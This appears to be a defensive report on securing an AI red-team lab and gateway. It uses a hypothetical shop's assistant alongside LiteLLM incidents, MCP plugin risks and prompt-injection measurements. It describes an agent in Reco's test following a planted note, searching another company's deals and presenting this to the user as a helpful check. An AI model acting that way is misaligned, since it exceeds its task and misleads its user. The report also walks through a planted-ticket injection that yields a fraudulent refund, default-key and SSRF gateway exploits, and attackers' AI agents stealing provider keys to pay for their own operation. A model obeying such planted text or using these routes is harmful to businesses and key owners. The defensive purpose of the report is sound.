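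Container images carry a similar risk because their labels, called tags, can point to different images over time. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable" all pointed to malicious images during the attack. A team that had chosen the stable tag out of caution also got the malware.

Test machines are especially exposed to malicious package releases because many teams rebuild them often, so that leftovers from one test do not affect the next. Suppose a machine installs the newest LiteLLM once a day at a random time. The malicious version was on PyPI for 104 of the 1,440 minutes in a day, so the machine would have had about a 7% chance of installing it. A machine that installed the newest version every hour would have installed the malicious one at least once.

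The owner of a machine may not know that a package is installed on it. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM and reached one developer's computer, where a plugin had installed LiteLLM without the developer asking for it.

Pinning removes much of this risk. A pinned dependency names an exact version, ideally with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. LiteLLM's *Security Update* says users of its official container image escaped the March attack because the image had pinned dependencies. A hash helps only if it comes from a version the team already trusts. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that one of the malicious March releases passed the installer's integrity check. The attackers had published it with legitimate credentials, so the hash supplied with the package matched the malicious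 file.

Pinned software also misses security fixes. A team that waited a week before accepting any new release would have avoided the October malware but run software with known flaws for a week longer. LiteLLM warns that attackers with AI agents can quickly use a public fix to work out how to exploit the flaw it repairs. It now distributes fixes for its most severe flaws privately before publishing them. A team can limit the delay by reviewing urgent security releases individually and holding back the rest.

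Because an update alone does not clean an infected machine, the Korean post advises deleting the malicious files before reinstalling a clean version, and replacing every secret the machine could reach. It is simpler to rebuild a test machine from scratch, but the secrets still need replacing.

### Flaws in the testing tools

The March attack started with Trivy, a program that scans software for known weaknesses, which LiteLLM used in its automated build process. Attackers had compromised Trivy and used it to obtain a token that let them publish packages, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). A scanner has to read the code it checks but doesn't need permission to publish it.

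LiteLLM responded by planning separate environments for unit tests, integration tests, security scans and releases, so that a compromised component in one could do less damage in the others. It also began replacing long-lived publishing credentials with temporary ones. These changes did not stop the October attack, because the attacker had an owner's token that could override the restrictions on releases.

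Tools for testing plugins have had serious flaws as well. Before version 0.14.1, MCP Inspector, which developers use to try out MCP servers, did not authenticate requests to the component that starts those servers as local programs (CVE-2025-49596). Anyone who could send a request to that component could therefore run commands on the tester's computer.

LiteLLM's gateway had a related flaw, CVE-2026-30623, in its functions for adding an MCP server and for previewing one before use. The underlying code ran whatever command it received. LiteLLM stresses that an attacker needed a valid gateway key to exploit the flaw, and the fixed versions also require administrator rights. Needing a key would have been weak protection for the shop, because an intruder with the tester's key could have run commands on the gateway and taken the provider's key. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that a scan of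 public LiteLLM servers found some gateways that attackers could use without a stolen key.

eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers have exploited CVE-2026-42271, another LiteLLM flaw, which lets someone with a valid login run commands.

### The theft of METR's key

In March 2026 a researcher at METR was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, which held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, behind a Google login. But an AI had written much of the application with little checking ("vibe-coding"), and it had a fail-open flaw, so when the login check broke, the application let everyone in without any warning. It stayed open for several days.

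METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites for names that suggested AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its provider key and got it. They also added their own login key so they could return to the server. Over the next three weeks, they used model credits worth about $600,000.

The model's developer had provided the credits for free, so no bill alerted METR. The key had no spending limit, and METR had no way to set one at the time. Large evaluations regularly used huge numbers of tokens, so heavy use looked normal. Staff were also used to rate-limit errors, many of them spurious, and the internal dashboard did not show all users which requests had hit those limits.

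The shop's staging system has the same monitoring problem. METR discovered the theft when staff realised that the extra usage did not come from any evaluation. They traced it to the personal server, shut the server down and replaced its credentials.

The compromise was limited to one key for public models. The researcher had no access to METR's more sensitive data or keys, and METR and its security consultants found no further compromise. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping its credentials on outside machines, and it now reviews the security of any application a researcher wants to make public. It has also added spending alerts where possible and made its credentials expire sooner.

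### Building an isolated lab

An isolated lab lets testers attack a copy of the system while limiting what an intruder could take or reach. The shop would put its red-team machine and a copy of the assistant on a separate network, with no connection to its offices or production systems. The shop's existing gateway serves both staging and production, so the lab would need its own gateway and a separate account with the model provider.

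The next step is to block outbound access, meaning connections from lab machines to the outside. The red-team machine needs to reach only the lab's gateway, the copy of the assistant and an internal store of approved packages. Under these rules, the October malware could still have collected secrets, but it could not have sent them to its web address. Exceptions need care because many testers download tools from GitHub, and a lab that allowed all of GitHub would have let the malware look up its server's address there, though not contact the server.

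Keys in the lab should expire quickly. LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after it was exposed, but a one-day key would have expired by then. Short lifetimes help less against an intruder who still has access to the machine. The October malware repeated its search every hour, and METR's attacker had a way back into the server, so either could have collected a new key when the old one expired.

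A spending limit caps the loss even while a theft goes unnoticed. The attacker who stole METR's key used an average of about $29,000 in credits a day. With a limit of $1,000 a day, the same three weeks would have cost at most $21,000. The shop could set a limit for each planned test and revoke the key when the test ends. Staff could then spot any use outside the plan, which would help because METR's staff could tell little from the volume of traffic alone.

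Packages should come from the internal store, with pinned versions and hashes. Someone other than the automated installer should approve each new version, and the machine that scans packages should have no credentials for publishing or deployment.

Logs belong on a separate system where the red-team machine can add entries but cannot change or delete them, so that an intruder on that machine cannot erase the evidence. The logging software should also remove credentials from entries before storing them. In March 2026 LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy login headers, including API keys in plain text, into its spending logs and monitoring records.

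OWASP's GenAI Red Team Lab provides some of the parts for such a setup: a mock model API, a vector database and object storage, which holds files. A mock API accepts the same kind of requests as a provider's service, but returns prepared answers or passes the prompt to a local model instead of contacting the provider. In the shop's lab, the vector database could hold invented tickets and the object storage could hold photographs of broken kettles. Because the lab wouldn't use a provider, it would contain no provider key to steal, and no one could run up a bill with the provider.

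### What isolation costs in realism

A mock API is better for testing the software around a model than for testing the model itself. The shop can have it return a request for a £10,000 refund every time, then check that the application refuses. The real model might produce such a request only once in a hundred attempts, so the mock makes this test faster and more reliable. But prepared answers can't show how often a planted ticket would cause the real model to make the request, and a different model run locally may respond differently to the same ticket. To measure this, the lab needs a connection to the provider, with a short-lived key and a spending limit.

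Blocking outbound access also changes the test results. If the assistant tries to send a customer's address to an outside website and the lab's firewall stops it, the testers don't know whether production would have stopped it. They can put a harmless imitation of the website inside the lab to see what the assistant sends, but they have to check production's network rules separately. Pinned packages can also make the lab differ from production if production uses other versions.

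Inconvenient controls can also weaken security. If testers have to wait days for permission to install a tool, some may use their own computers or rented servers, where none of the lab's protections apply. METR tries to reserve its tight controls for sensitive data and make work easier for researchers who handle less sensitive material. The shop could similarly let testers use the mock API freely and require approval only for the real model.

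Isolating a test lab can also hide a route that attackers could use. In the earlier example, the shop's most valuable fix was to stop a staging token from working in production. A red team would never find that problem in a lab that uses its own invented tokens. Someone has to present the actual staging token to the production ticket system, under supervision, and check whether the system rejects it.

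## How do attackers get in through a test model API?

A test model API has to accept requests over a network, so an attacker may be able to reach it without first taking over a tester's computer. In the shop, the API runs on the same gateway as production, so breaking into it would give an attacker much more than free use of a test model.

### How a gateway handles a request

LiteLLM, the gateway whose release system attackers took over in October 2026, works in a fairly typical way. It gives each caller a virtual key that only the gateway accepts. For each request, it looks up the key's user and team and the routes the key may use, as Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* explains. A route is an address on the gateway for one function, such as sending a prompt or creating a key. Ordinary users can call models and manage their own keys, while full administrators bypass the route checks.

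The gateway then selects the provider that hosts the requested model, attaches that provider's real key and forwards the prompt. When the reply comes back, the gateway records the usage and, in many setups, the text of the prompt and reply.

Applications never handle the providers' keys, and a company can cut off one application by deleting its virtual key. But all the providers' keys are in one place. LiteLLM encrypts the credentials it stores but must decrypt them to use them. Someone who takes over the server therefore gets the decryption secrets along with the keys, and can read every prompt and response that passes through, as The Hacker News (2026) notes.

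An intruder may also be able to change the replies. Penligent, a security vendor, describes research by Obsidian in which an attacker who controlled the gateway could rewrite a model's output and steer the agents that rely on it. In the shop, an intruder could change the model's request for a £10 refund to £1,000 without using prompt injection. The application could not detect the change, because it receives all the model's replies through the gateway.

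### Hosted APIs and self-hosted servers

The provider of a hosted model API runs the model, checks a key on every request and bills the key's owner. An attacker needs a key, or control of a gateway that has one.

A self-hosted inference server, such as Ollama or vLLM, is a program that runs a downloaded model on the company's own machine. There may be no provider key to steal, but the company has to control access itself. Ollama normally accepts connections only from the computer it runs on and requires no key. vLLM requires a key only if the operator sets one. A developer who opens either server to the network so that colleagues can test a model may also give strangers access.

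Intruders who reach a test model API can run their own prompts on the victim's hardware. The owner may not notice, because the theft slows tests rather than producing a large bill. If the server software also has a flaw that lets callers run commands, the intruders gain a foothold on the machine.

### Wiz's survey of public gateways

In February 2026, researchers at Wiz looked for LiteLLM gateways on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. They found 3,074, of which 294 (9.6%) accepted the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026), 191 of these had no key set and would have accepted anything, while the other 103 still used the example key.

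LiteLLM calls this credential the master key. It identifies the administrator, and setting it turns on authentication. Before version 1.82.0, a gateway that started without a master key gave every caller full administrator rights. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* reports that two common ways of installing LiteLLM still came with the example key in September.

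The 9.6% covers only gateways visible to Shodan, so it is weak evidence about those on private networks. It is also out of date. A second scan in August found more than 85,000 instances, but Wiz believes most were test systems or honeypots, which are decoys that record attacks. Honeypots also make counts of exposed Ollama and vLLM servers hard to interpret, because a scanner cannot easily tell a honeypot from a neglected server.

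Anyone with the master key can read the providers' keys. Wiz researchers also used the master key to run code with the highest privileges inside the gateway's container, through a LiteLLM feature that lets administrators add their own Python code to filter prompts.

They also obtained cloud credentials. A machine rented from a cloud company can usually get temporary credentials for the renter's account from an internal address called the metadata service. LiteLLM administrators can create a route that forwards requests to any address, so the researchers pointed one at the metadata service and received the machine's credentials. A stricter version of the service requires special headers, but LiteLLM could forward those too. If the shop's gateway had permission to read stored files, an attacker could use the example key to reach copies of customers' tickets without going through the assistant.

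Shriki of Wiz stresses that the code-execution flaw gives control of the server, while LiteLLM rates its severity at 2.1 out of 10 because the attacker must already be an administrator. That rating makes sense for a gateway with a secret master key, but on the 294 gateways in the survey, anyone could become an administrator. LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on such setup mistakes. The forwarding feature has no fix because LiteLLM's threat model treats administrators as trusted. As of September, The Hacker News knew of no real attack that had used it.

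### Flaws in the gateway's code

A strong master key does not help if the gateway fails to check what its users may do. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the security company Check Point described two flaws in LiteLLM versions before 1.83.9.

CVE-2026-35029 is a missing authorisation check in LiteLLM. The gateway identified its users but did not check that they were administrators before letting them change its configuration while it was running. An ordinary user could make it load malicious Python code from cloud storage and so take over the server. In the shop, an attacker could have done this with the tester's gateway key. *LiteLLMの脆弱性* (三村, 2026) reported in early September that Zenity Labs had already seen attempts to exploit this flaw.

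CVE-2026-59823 is a server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send a request to a destination they choose. This is particularly harmful on a gateway because it attaches a provider's key to the requests it forwards. An attacker who can change the destination can get the key without breaking into the database.

Researchers found other flaws in LiteLLM in 2026:

| Flaw | Type | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains | Fixed in |
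|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42271 | Command injection: the server runs a caller's text as a command | A valid login | Ability to run commands on the server | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Missing authorisation check | Any account | Control of the configuration, then the server | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Server-side request forgery | Any account | Providers' keys | 1.83.9 |
| Obsidian's chain of three flaws | Authorisation bypass leading to code execution | An ordinary account | Administrator rights and the ability to run code | 1.83.14 |

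The last column matters because a team that updates only far enough to fix one flaw can remain exposed to another. Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway* warns teams about this if they stopped updating after installing version 1.83.7 to fix the command injection. All these fixes were available by early May, so by October the flaws mainly threatened gateways that nobody had updated for months, probably including forgotten test gateways.

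All four rows require an account, but Wiz found a flaw that did not. LiteLLM's MCP endpoint accepted both the gateway's own keys and login tokens for outside services such as GitHub. When a key failed the gateway's check, the gateway treated it as an outside token and let the caller in, even if the key was made up (CVE-2026-59822). The caller could then use any plugin an administrator had made available to all keys. Shriki reports that hundreds of public gateways had the flaw and that attackers exploited it on Wiz's decoys.

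### The ARTEX campaign

From 3 October to 5 November 2026, some of Amazon's decoy servers, which imitated model APIs, received requests from attackers' AI agents. CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, reported that the agents ran on ARTEX, an open-source tool that uses AI to run penetration tests (trial attacks to find weaknesses). The agents used the decoys as their model. An agent has to send its model the context of its task, so Amazon received the attackers' instructions, records of earlier steps and notes on what the agents had found.

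Digital Matters' *AI Agents Are Hunting Exposed AI Gateways for API Keys* (2026) describes the campaign that these records revealed. The agents searched for AI applications open to the internet, extracted the provider keys stored in them, tested them and added the working ones to a pool. They then used the pooled keys to pay for the models that powered further searches. This cycle explains the title of Baba Aissa's *Pirater pour survivre* (2026), which is French for "hacking to survive".

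Amazon's list of targets included gateways, such as LiteLLM and One API, and programs for building or using AI applications, such as Dify, Open WebUI and Ollama. Dify keeps provider keys in its settings, so a trial chatbot built in it can expose a key the whole company uses.

Most of the methods were simple. The agents looked for unfinished installations that any visitor could claim, administration pages without a login, and default passwords, including LiteLLM's example master key. They also looked for secrets in debug pages and in code that websites send to browsers. Some used known flaws in other tools, Langflow and RAGFlow. Amazon listed server-side request forgery against metadata services as another method. Attackers were therefore pursuing the kind of cloud credentials that Wiz had reached in its tests, though not necessarily through LiteLLM.

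The agents graded each find as level 1 for a lead, level 2 for a working key, or level 3 for a measurable gain, such as readable data or a balance to spend. They gave low priority to keys that had been public for more than 30 days, presumably because owners have often revoked such keys or other thieves have used them up.

ARTEX remains available even though its developer has removed the original code from GitHub. Arete, a company that responds to cyberattacks, was tracking about 4,100 internet addresses that might host copies.

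### What decoys can and cannot show

A decoy has no legitimate users, so almost everything it receives is a scan or an attack, which makes it useful for learning what attackers try and how quickly. *AWS誘捕系統實測 AI Agent不到13分鐘狂飆94項入侵指令* (林, 2026) reports that the median time before a new Amazon decoy received its first attack on an AI-related flaw fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026. The fastest attack came after 87 seconds. A tester who exposes a gateway to the internet for one afternoon therefore cannot assume that nobody will find it.

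Recorded attempts to exploit AI software also rose, from about 689,000 in the first quarter of 2026 to 6.2 million in the third. The number of attackers may not have risen as much, because a few automated attackers can make a great many attempts. One AI agent carried out 94 operations on a decoy in under 13 minutes.

Decoys reveal much less about victims, because their owners leave them open on purpose. A successful attack on one doesn't show how many real gateways are equally open. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that Amazon's evidence comes from decoys, not from a victim's own investigation. The ARTEX records are more informative than most because they describe work against hundreds of other targets. But the records were written by AI agents, which can overstate their success, and they cover only the agents that happened to use a decoy.

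*When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks that Microsoft investigated on a LiteLLM gateway, a RAGFlow deployment and Kestra, a program for running automated workflows. The attackers stole credentials and mined cryptocurrency. Expert Insights' *Amazon Bedrock AI Gateway Compromised By Cryptomining Malware* (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace detected another LiteLLM server downloading mining software in June. These cases confirm that attackers get into real gateways, but they are too few to show how often.

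### Use and resale of stolen access

Attackers can test stolen credentials almost immediately. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes placing fake Amazon cloud credentials on decoys, in the kinds of files that often hold an application's secrets. One operator took 53 of them in six days and, within ten seconds of each theft, tried the credentials on the cheapest text-generating model on Bedrock, Amazon's hosted-model service. Such a test costs almost nothing and shows whether the credentials work, so a single tiny request from an unfamiliar address can be an early warning of theft.

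*“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) links a series of attacks by AI agents on AI developer platforms to large-scale theft of model access. At least nine such platforms disclosed security incidents in October 2026.

There is less evidence of resale. The most direct evidence is Unit 42's finding that criminals feed stolen keys into grey-market services. Rankiteo's *AWS and Operation Bizarre Bazaar Victims* summarises a case from FortiGuard Labs in which an attacker used a leaked administrator key to create a new user in the victim's cloud account, then subscribed to expensive models to make money from the access. Some of the ARTEX targets were themselves tools for reselling keys, so the attackers may have stolen from resellers as well as ordinary companies. The market's size and prices remain unclear, but attackers who can use the access to run their own agents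 have a reason to steal it even without a buyer.

### How test APIs differ from production

Testers often change an API's settings to make their work easier, and several of these changes also help an intruder.

| Setting on the test API | Why testers want it | What it gives an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Content filters off | To see how the model behaves by itself | A model for harmful requests, and a place to practise |
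| Detailed error messages | To find faults quickly | Software versions, internal addresses and sometimes credentials |
| One key for the whole team | To avoid setting up accounts | Access that is hard to trace and awkward to revoke |
| Full prompt logs | To reproduce a failure | The assistant's instructions, successful attack prompts and any secrets in the text |

Turning off a test API's filters helps an attacker study the model, but a prompt that works without the filters may still fail in production. The attacker learns more if callers can switch the filters on and off, because comparing the results shows whether the model or a filter stopped a prompt.

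Diagnostic functions can leak credentials. The LiteLLM gateway once had a flaw in its health check, a route that reports whether the gateway and its models are working. Zero Day Initiative's *LiteLLM Information health API_KEY Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) explains that a logged-in attacker could use the flaw to obtain stored credentials. If a whole team shares one key, an attacker can log in with any copy of it.

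Test credentials can also give attackers access to more than the test system. Sysdig investigated an intrusion that began when attackers found valid test credentials in public cloud storage, beside documents meant for AI models. The attackers had searched for storage with names typical of AI tools. The credentials gave limited access to Bedrock, but also several read and write permissions on Lambda, Amazon's service for running code. The victim had probably created the account to automate model tasks.

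A gateway that keeps full logs is another store of sensitive text. In the shop, those logs would include every ticket that worked against the assistant, so an intruder could collect the red team's results without breaking into the red-team machine. Because staging and production share the gateway, the intruder might also find real customers' conversations.

### Closing the routes

A private network would have kept outsiders away from all 294 open gateways in Wiz's survey. If a gateway must be reachable from the internet, Application Security Standards recommends exposing only the route for sending prompts and keeping the administration pages private. The shop still needs a strong master key, because an intruder on the red-team machine is already inside the private network. Replacing the example key doesn't require a software update.

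Giving each application and tester a separate virtual key limits what an attacker can do with a stolen one, and the shop can revoke that key without interrupting everyone else. But CVE-2026-35029 let ordinary users do things their role should have prevented, so Check Point advises companies to test permissions in practice. The shop could try to change the gateway's configuration with a tester's key, and treat any result other than a refusal as a fault.

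Virtual keys and gateway spending limits offer no protection once someone has stolen the provider key that the gateway uses, because the thief can call the provider directly. Suppose the shop allows five test programs $50 a day each. The gateway will stop them at a total of $250, but the thief can keep spending unless the shop also limits the provider account, at perhaps $300 a day. If staging has its own provider account, as in the isolated lab, this limit can be low without interrupting service to customers.

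Removing the gateway's unused endpoints, the addresses where it accepts requests, also removes any flaws in them. CVE-2026-42271 was in endpoints for testing an MCP server, and a gateway rarely needs those endpoints once its set of plugins is settled. The shop could also block functions that run custom code or forward requests to arbitrary addresses.

The gateway's outbound access also needs limits. If the gateway can contact only the model providers, an attacker who exploits CVE-2026-59823 cannot redirect a key to their own server. Blocking the metadata service would protect the cloud credentials, but some gateways need it to log in to model services such as Bedrock. In that case, the shop can restrict the gateway's cloud permissions to calling the models it uses, so stolen credentials would not give access to the company's files.

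Application Security Standards also recommends keeping provider keys in a secrets manager, a separate service that supplies them when the gateway needs them. This protects the keys if someone copies the gateway's database or configuration files. It helps less against an intruder who can run code on the gateway, because the keys have to be in memory while the gateway uses them. eSecurity Planet reports that attackers on Wiz's decoys searched LiteLLM's running process for its master key. After such an intrusion, as with an infected test machine, the shop would have to replace every credential the gateway could reach, including the plugins' tokens.

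## What can an attacker do through a plugin?

An attacker can misuse a plugin without a stolen key. In the shop, a customer account and a ticket may be enough, because the model reads text written by strangers before it chooses which plugin calls to request.

### How a plugin call works

A model learns what a plugin does from ordinary text. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the official MCP specification, sets out the sequence of a call. For the refund plugin, it looks like this:

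1. The application asks the plugin for a list of its tools. Each entry contains a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which defines the arguments the tool accepts. The refund tool accepts an order number and an amount.
2. The application adds these entries to the prompt, next to the shop's instructions and the conversation.
3. The model outputs a request that names the refund tool and fills in the order number and the amount.
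4. The application sends the request to the plugin with a credential. The plugin checks the credential, then presents its own payment key to the payment company.
5. The plugin returns a result or an error message. The application adds it to the prompt, and the model outputs another request or a reply to the customer.

Text from a plugin can enter the prompt as a description, a result or an error message, and an attacker who controls any of these can put an instruction in it. The specification recommends passing many error messages to the model so that it can correct its request and try again.

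The model chooses the order number and the amount, so its output determines what the credential in step 4 is good for.

### How MCP delegates authority

In MCP's terms, the shop's application is the host and each plugin is a server. The host creates a separate client, a small connecting component, for each server. A server may run on the same machine as the host or somewhere on the internet. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host decides which connections to allow, handles users' consent and keeps the full conversation. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

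This separation limits what a server can access directly, but the host puts text from every server into the same prompt. A sentence that the ticket plugin returns can end up as an argument to the refund plugin, even though the two plugins never connect.

At each step from the customer's login to the payment company, the recipient sees only the credential it was sent. The payment company can tell that the key belongs to the shop, but not whether a customer wanted the refund, or which one.

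Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids token passthrough, in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. Callers could then bypass the server's own limits and muddle its logs, and a thief could use one stolen token on several services. *MCP Security Best Practices*, from the security company Bastion, still lists this among the most common mistakes in production.

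Until July 2026, a server using the Model Context Protocol (MCP) could link a call to earlier ones through a session. A major revision that month removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A server that needs to remember something now returns an identifier, such as a basket number, and the model copies it into later calls. Akamai, a security company, credits the revision with ending session hijacking in the protocol, but warns that leaving applications to manage state could open new routes to customers' data.

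The order number in the shop is an identifier of this kind. It is in the prompt, where planted text may cause the model to replace it with another. The specification therefore advises servers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to access whatever the identifier refers to.

### From a planted ticket to an unwanted refund

An attacker could buy an expensive coffee machine from the shop and try to get a refund without returning it. To do this, the attacker files a ticket about a broken kettle and adds a fake internal note from the shop's staff, with an instruction to refund the coffee machine whenever someone reports a faulty kettle.

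The ticket goes into the production document store. Some days later, an honest customer asks the assistant about a kettle that won't switch off. The application searches for similar complaints, finds the attacker's ticket and adds it to the prompt.

The model now has the shop's instructions, the customer's question, the refund tool's description and the false note in one sequence of tokens. If it treats the note as an instruction, it outputs a refund request with the attacker's order number. The application sends the request with its usual access token. The refund plugin accepts the access token, and the payment company accepts the plugin's key and refunds the attacker's card.

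The result goes back into the prompt, and the model writes a helpful reply about the kettle. The honest customer sees nothing odd. The logs record a valid request from the right application during a conversation about a faulty product.

The attack works only if the application retrieves the ticket, the model follows the instructions in it, and the plugin accepts an order that belongs to someone outside the conversation. The shop can prevent the last of these with a few lines of ordinary code.

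The security company Reco ran a similar test on a customer-management agent that used Anthropic's Fable model. Its testers put a fake internal routing note in a sales record. The agent had instructions to treat such records as passive data and flag any commands in them, but it followed the note, searched for another company's deals, and presented the search to the user as a helpful check. This single success shows that such an attack can work on a recent model, but not how often it does.

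### The confused-deputy problem

A confused deputy is a program that misuses its authority because someone without that authority induced it to. In the shop, the deputy is the application, which is allowed to request refunds. The attacker, who isn't allowed to, uses the planted ticket to get the application to request one on their behalf.

The refund plugin doesn't check whether this customer is allowed to have this order refunded. Stricter checks on credentials wouldn't help, because every credential in the chain is genuine. The plugin needs the customer's identity from the login system as well as the application's token. It can't rely on an identity that the model supplies as an argument, because planted text could change that along with the order number.

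Some plugin attacks don't involve the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) security guide describes a confused deputy problem in servers that connect many MCP clients to one outside service, such as a file-storage company. The server uses the same ID with that service for every client. When a user first approves the connection, the service may leave a cookie in the user's browser so it doesn't have to ask again.

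An attacker can then register a malicious client with the server, list their own web address as the destination for login codes, and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the approval screen. The server sends its login code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges the code for access as that user. The Model Context Protocol requires such servers to get the user's consent for each client before contacting the outside service, and to send codes only to an address that exactly matches the registered one.

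### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

The programmer Simon Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together make data theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls the untrusted text can get the model to read the private data and send it out, but this theft fails if any of the three capabilities is missing.

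In a March post about tool annotations (labels that describe a tool's behaviour), the Model Context Protocol project (2026) mentions a demonstration with a calendar plugin and a tool for running code. Researchers put a malicious instruction in the description of a calendar event. Both plugins worked as intended, and the danger came from using them in the same session.

The shop's assistant already reads private orders and strangers' tickets. If a developer adds a plugin that sends emails to any address, the assistant has all three capabilities. Nobody reviewing the email plugin alone would see the problem, so the shop needs to review the whole set of plugins whenever it adds one.

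Willison's rule covers data theft, so it would not have flagged the refund attack, which needs only untrusted text and a plugin that can do something valuable to the attacker. An analyst therefore has to look for plugins that can make changes, such as issuing a refund, as well as those that can send data out.

### Excessive permissions

A permission is excessive if a plugin doesn't need it for the task. The agent in Reco's test could search the deals of any company, although its user had asked for a follow-up message to one sales contact. The agent might still have followed the planted note if it could access only that contact's records, but the search would have returned nothing useful.

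Tokens often grant too much because developers request every permission upfront to avoid interrupting users later. The Model Context Protocol's guide recommends starting with permissions for low-risk reading and discovery, and requesting more when an operation first needs them. In the shop, the ticket plugin's token should only allow reading tickets, and an attacker who steals it should not be able to use it at the refund plugin.

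### Malicious and altered plugins

The person who runs a plugin also writes its description, which the model reads before making any call. In tool poisoning, the description contains an instruction for the model. In a "rug pull", the attacker changes a harmless description after the user has approved the plugin.

MCP lets a server change its list of tools and send a notification when it does. An application can store a hash of each approved tool's name, description and schema, and block any tool whose hash changes until someone reviews it. But the hash covers only that text, so the operator of a remote plugin can change the code behind it without changing the hash, for example to keep a copy of every ticket.

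Annotations have the same weakness. A plugin annotated as read-only can still delete files, so applications have to treat annotations from untrusted servers as unreliable. Bastion cites a 2025 demonstration in which the research company Invariant Labs used MCP to extract WhatsApp data.

A plugin that the shop installs on its own server can do more damage, because it normally runs with the same privileges as the application. An attacker can then read whatever the application can read, without having to influence the model. The precautions for Python packages on a red-team machine also apply here.

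### Unsafe handling of model output: CVE-2025-68664

Model output can also harm the software that processes it. LangChain, a widely used framework for building LLM applications, had a serious flaw of this kind until December 2025.

Programs often convert an object in memory to text so they can store or send it (serialization), then rebuild the object from that text (deserialization). LangChain marks its own serialized objects with a reserved key. GitHub's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) explains that the serialization functions did not escape this key, or mark it as plain content, when it appeared in ordinary data. When LangChain later rebuilt the data, it treated an attacker's text containing the key as one of its own objects.

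LangChain has a type of object that stands for a secret. By default, when LangChain rebuilt one of these objects, it fetched the value of an environment variable, a setting where many applications keep their API keys.

An attacker could start the process with prompt injection. Planted text could get the model to put the reserved structure in a response field for extra information, such as metadata. Ordinary features such as event streaming and message history then serialized and rebuilt the response, and the application replaced the structure with a real key.

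The researcher at Cyata (2025) who found the flaw also worked out how to steal a key without seeing the assistant's replies. One of the object types that LangChain would rebuild contacts a web address as soon as it is created. An attacker could choose the address and have the key sent there. The researcher suspected that the flaw could lead directly to running code but did not confirm a way to do it.

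The flaw has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and GitHub lists 12 ways of using LangChain that exposed an application to it. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 of the core package escape the reserved key, no longer fetch secrets by default and restrict which objects LangChain will rebuild.

These fixes were incomplete. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44843* (2026) reports that some older parts of LangChain still accepted too many types of object and that attackers could bypass the new escaping. Versions 0.3.85 and 1.3.3 fixed both flaws in May 2026. Applications that reduced incoming requests to plain text before passing them to LangChain were probably safe from the second flaw.

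A flaw like this one creates a route from the model's output to a key, even though the model in the shop has no credentials. A map that follows only credentials would not show this route, which runs through a component that most analysts would regard as routine infrastructure. The shop's application should therefore check the model's output, including the fields that no customer sees, as carefully as it checks what a customer types into a web form.

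### Staging plugins that call real services

The refund plugin in the shop's staging environment should call the payment company's test service. If a developer copies the production settings to staging, the plugin may call the real service. A tester's successful attack would then pay out real money, and an intruder with access only to staging could do the same.

This fault is hard to notice from the conversation because the tool has the same name, description and schema in both copies, and a test service returns the same kind of result as a real one. To find it, someone has to check which address the plugin contacts and which account its key belongs to. A firewall rule that stops staging from reaching the real payment service would also turn the mistake into a harmless error.

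Some services have no test version, so developers may deliberately connect staging to the real one. In that case, a read-only key limits the harm. The test credentials in the intrusion that Sysdig investigated, by contrast, allowed writing as well as reading.

### How often does prompt injection succeed?

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest detailed measurement, from a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Participants wrote text for one fixed place in an agent's input, such as an email or a product review. An attempt succeeded if the agent carried out a specified harmful action and its reply to the user gave no sign of it.

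Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3% of attempts. Attacks succeeded most often against agents that used tools (4.8%), compared with 2.5% for coding agents. The table compares the competition with *INFUSE*, a benchmark from October 2026, and with results that Anthropic published for its Claude models, as reported by VentureBeat and The Decoder.

| Source | Models | Conditions | Attackers' success |
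|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | 13 models from 2025 | Attackers saw the conversation and knew the target action | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of attempts |
| *INFUSE* | 19 models | 40 tasks, no added defences | 19.6% of runs on average |
| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, extended reasoning, no safeguards | 17.8% for one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
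| VentureBeat | Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| The Decoder | Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's own software | 0% in 129 scenarios |

The two results for Opus 4.6 show how much the setting matters, even for one model. The table doesn't give the risk for the shop's assistant, which has its own instructions, plugins and tickets.

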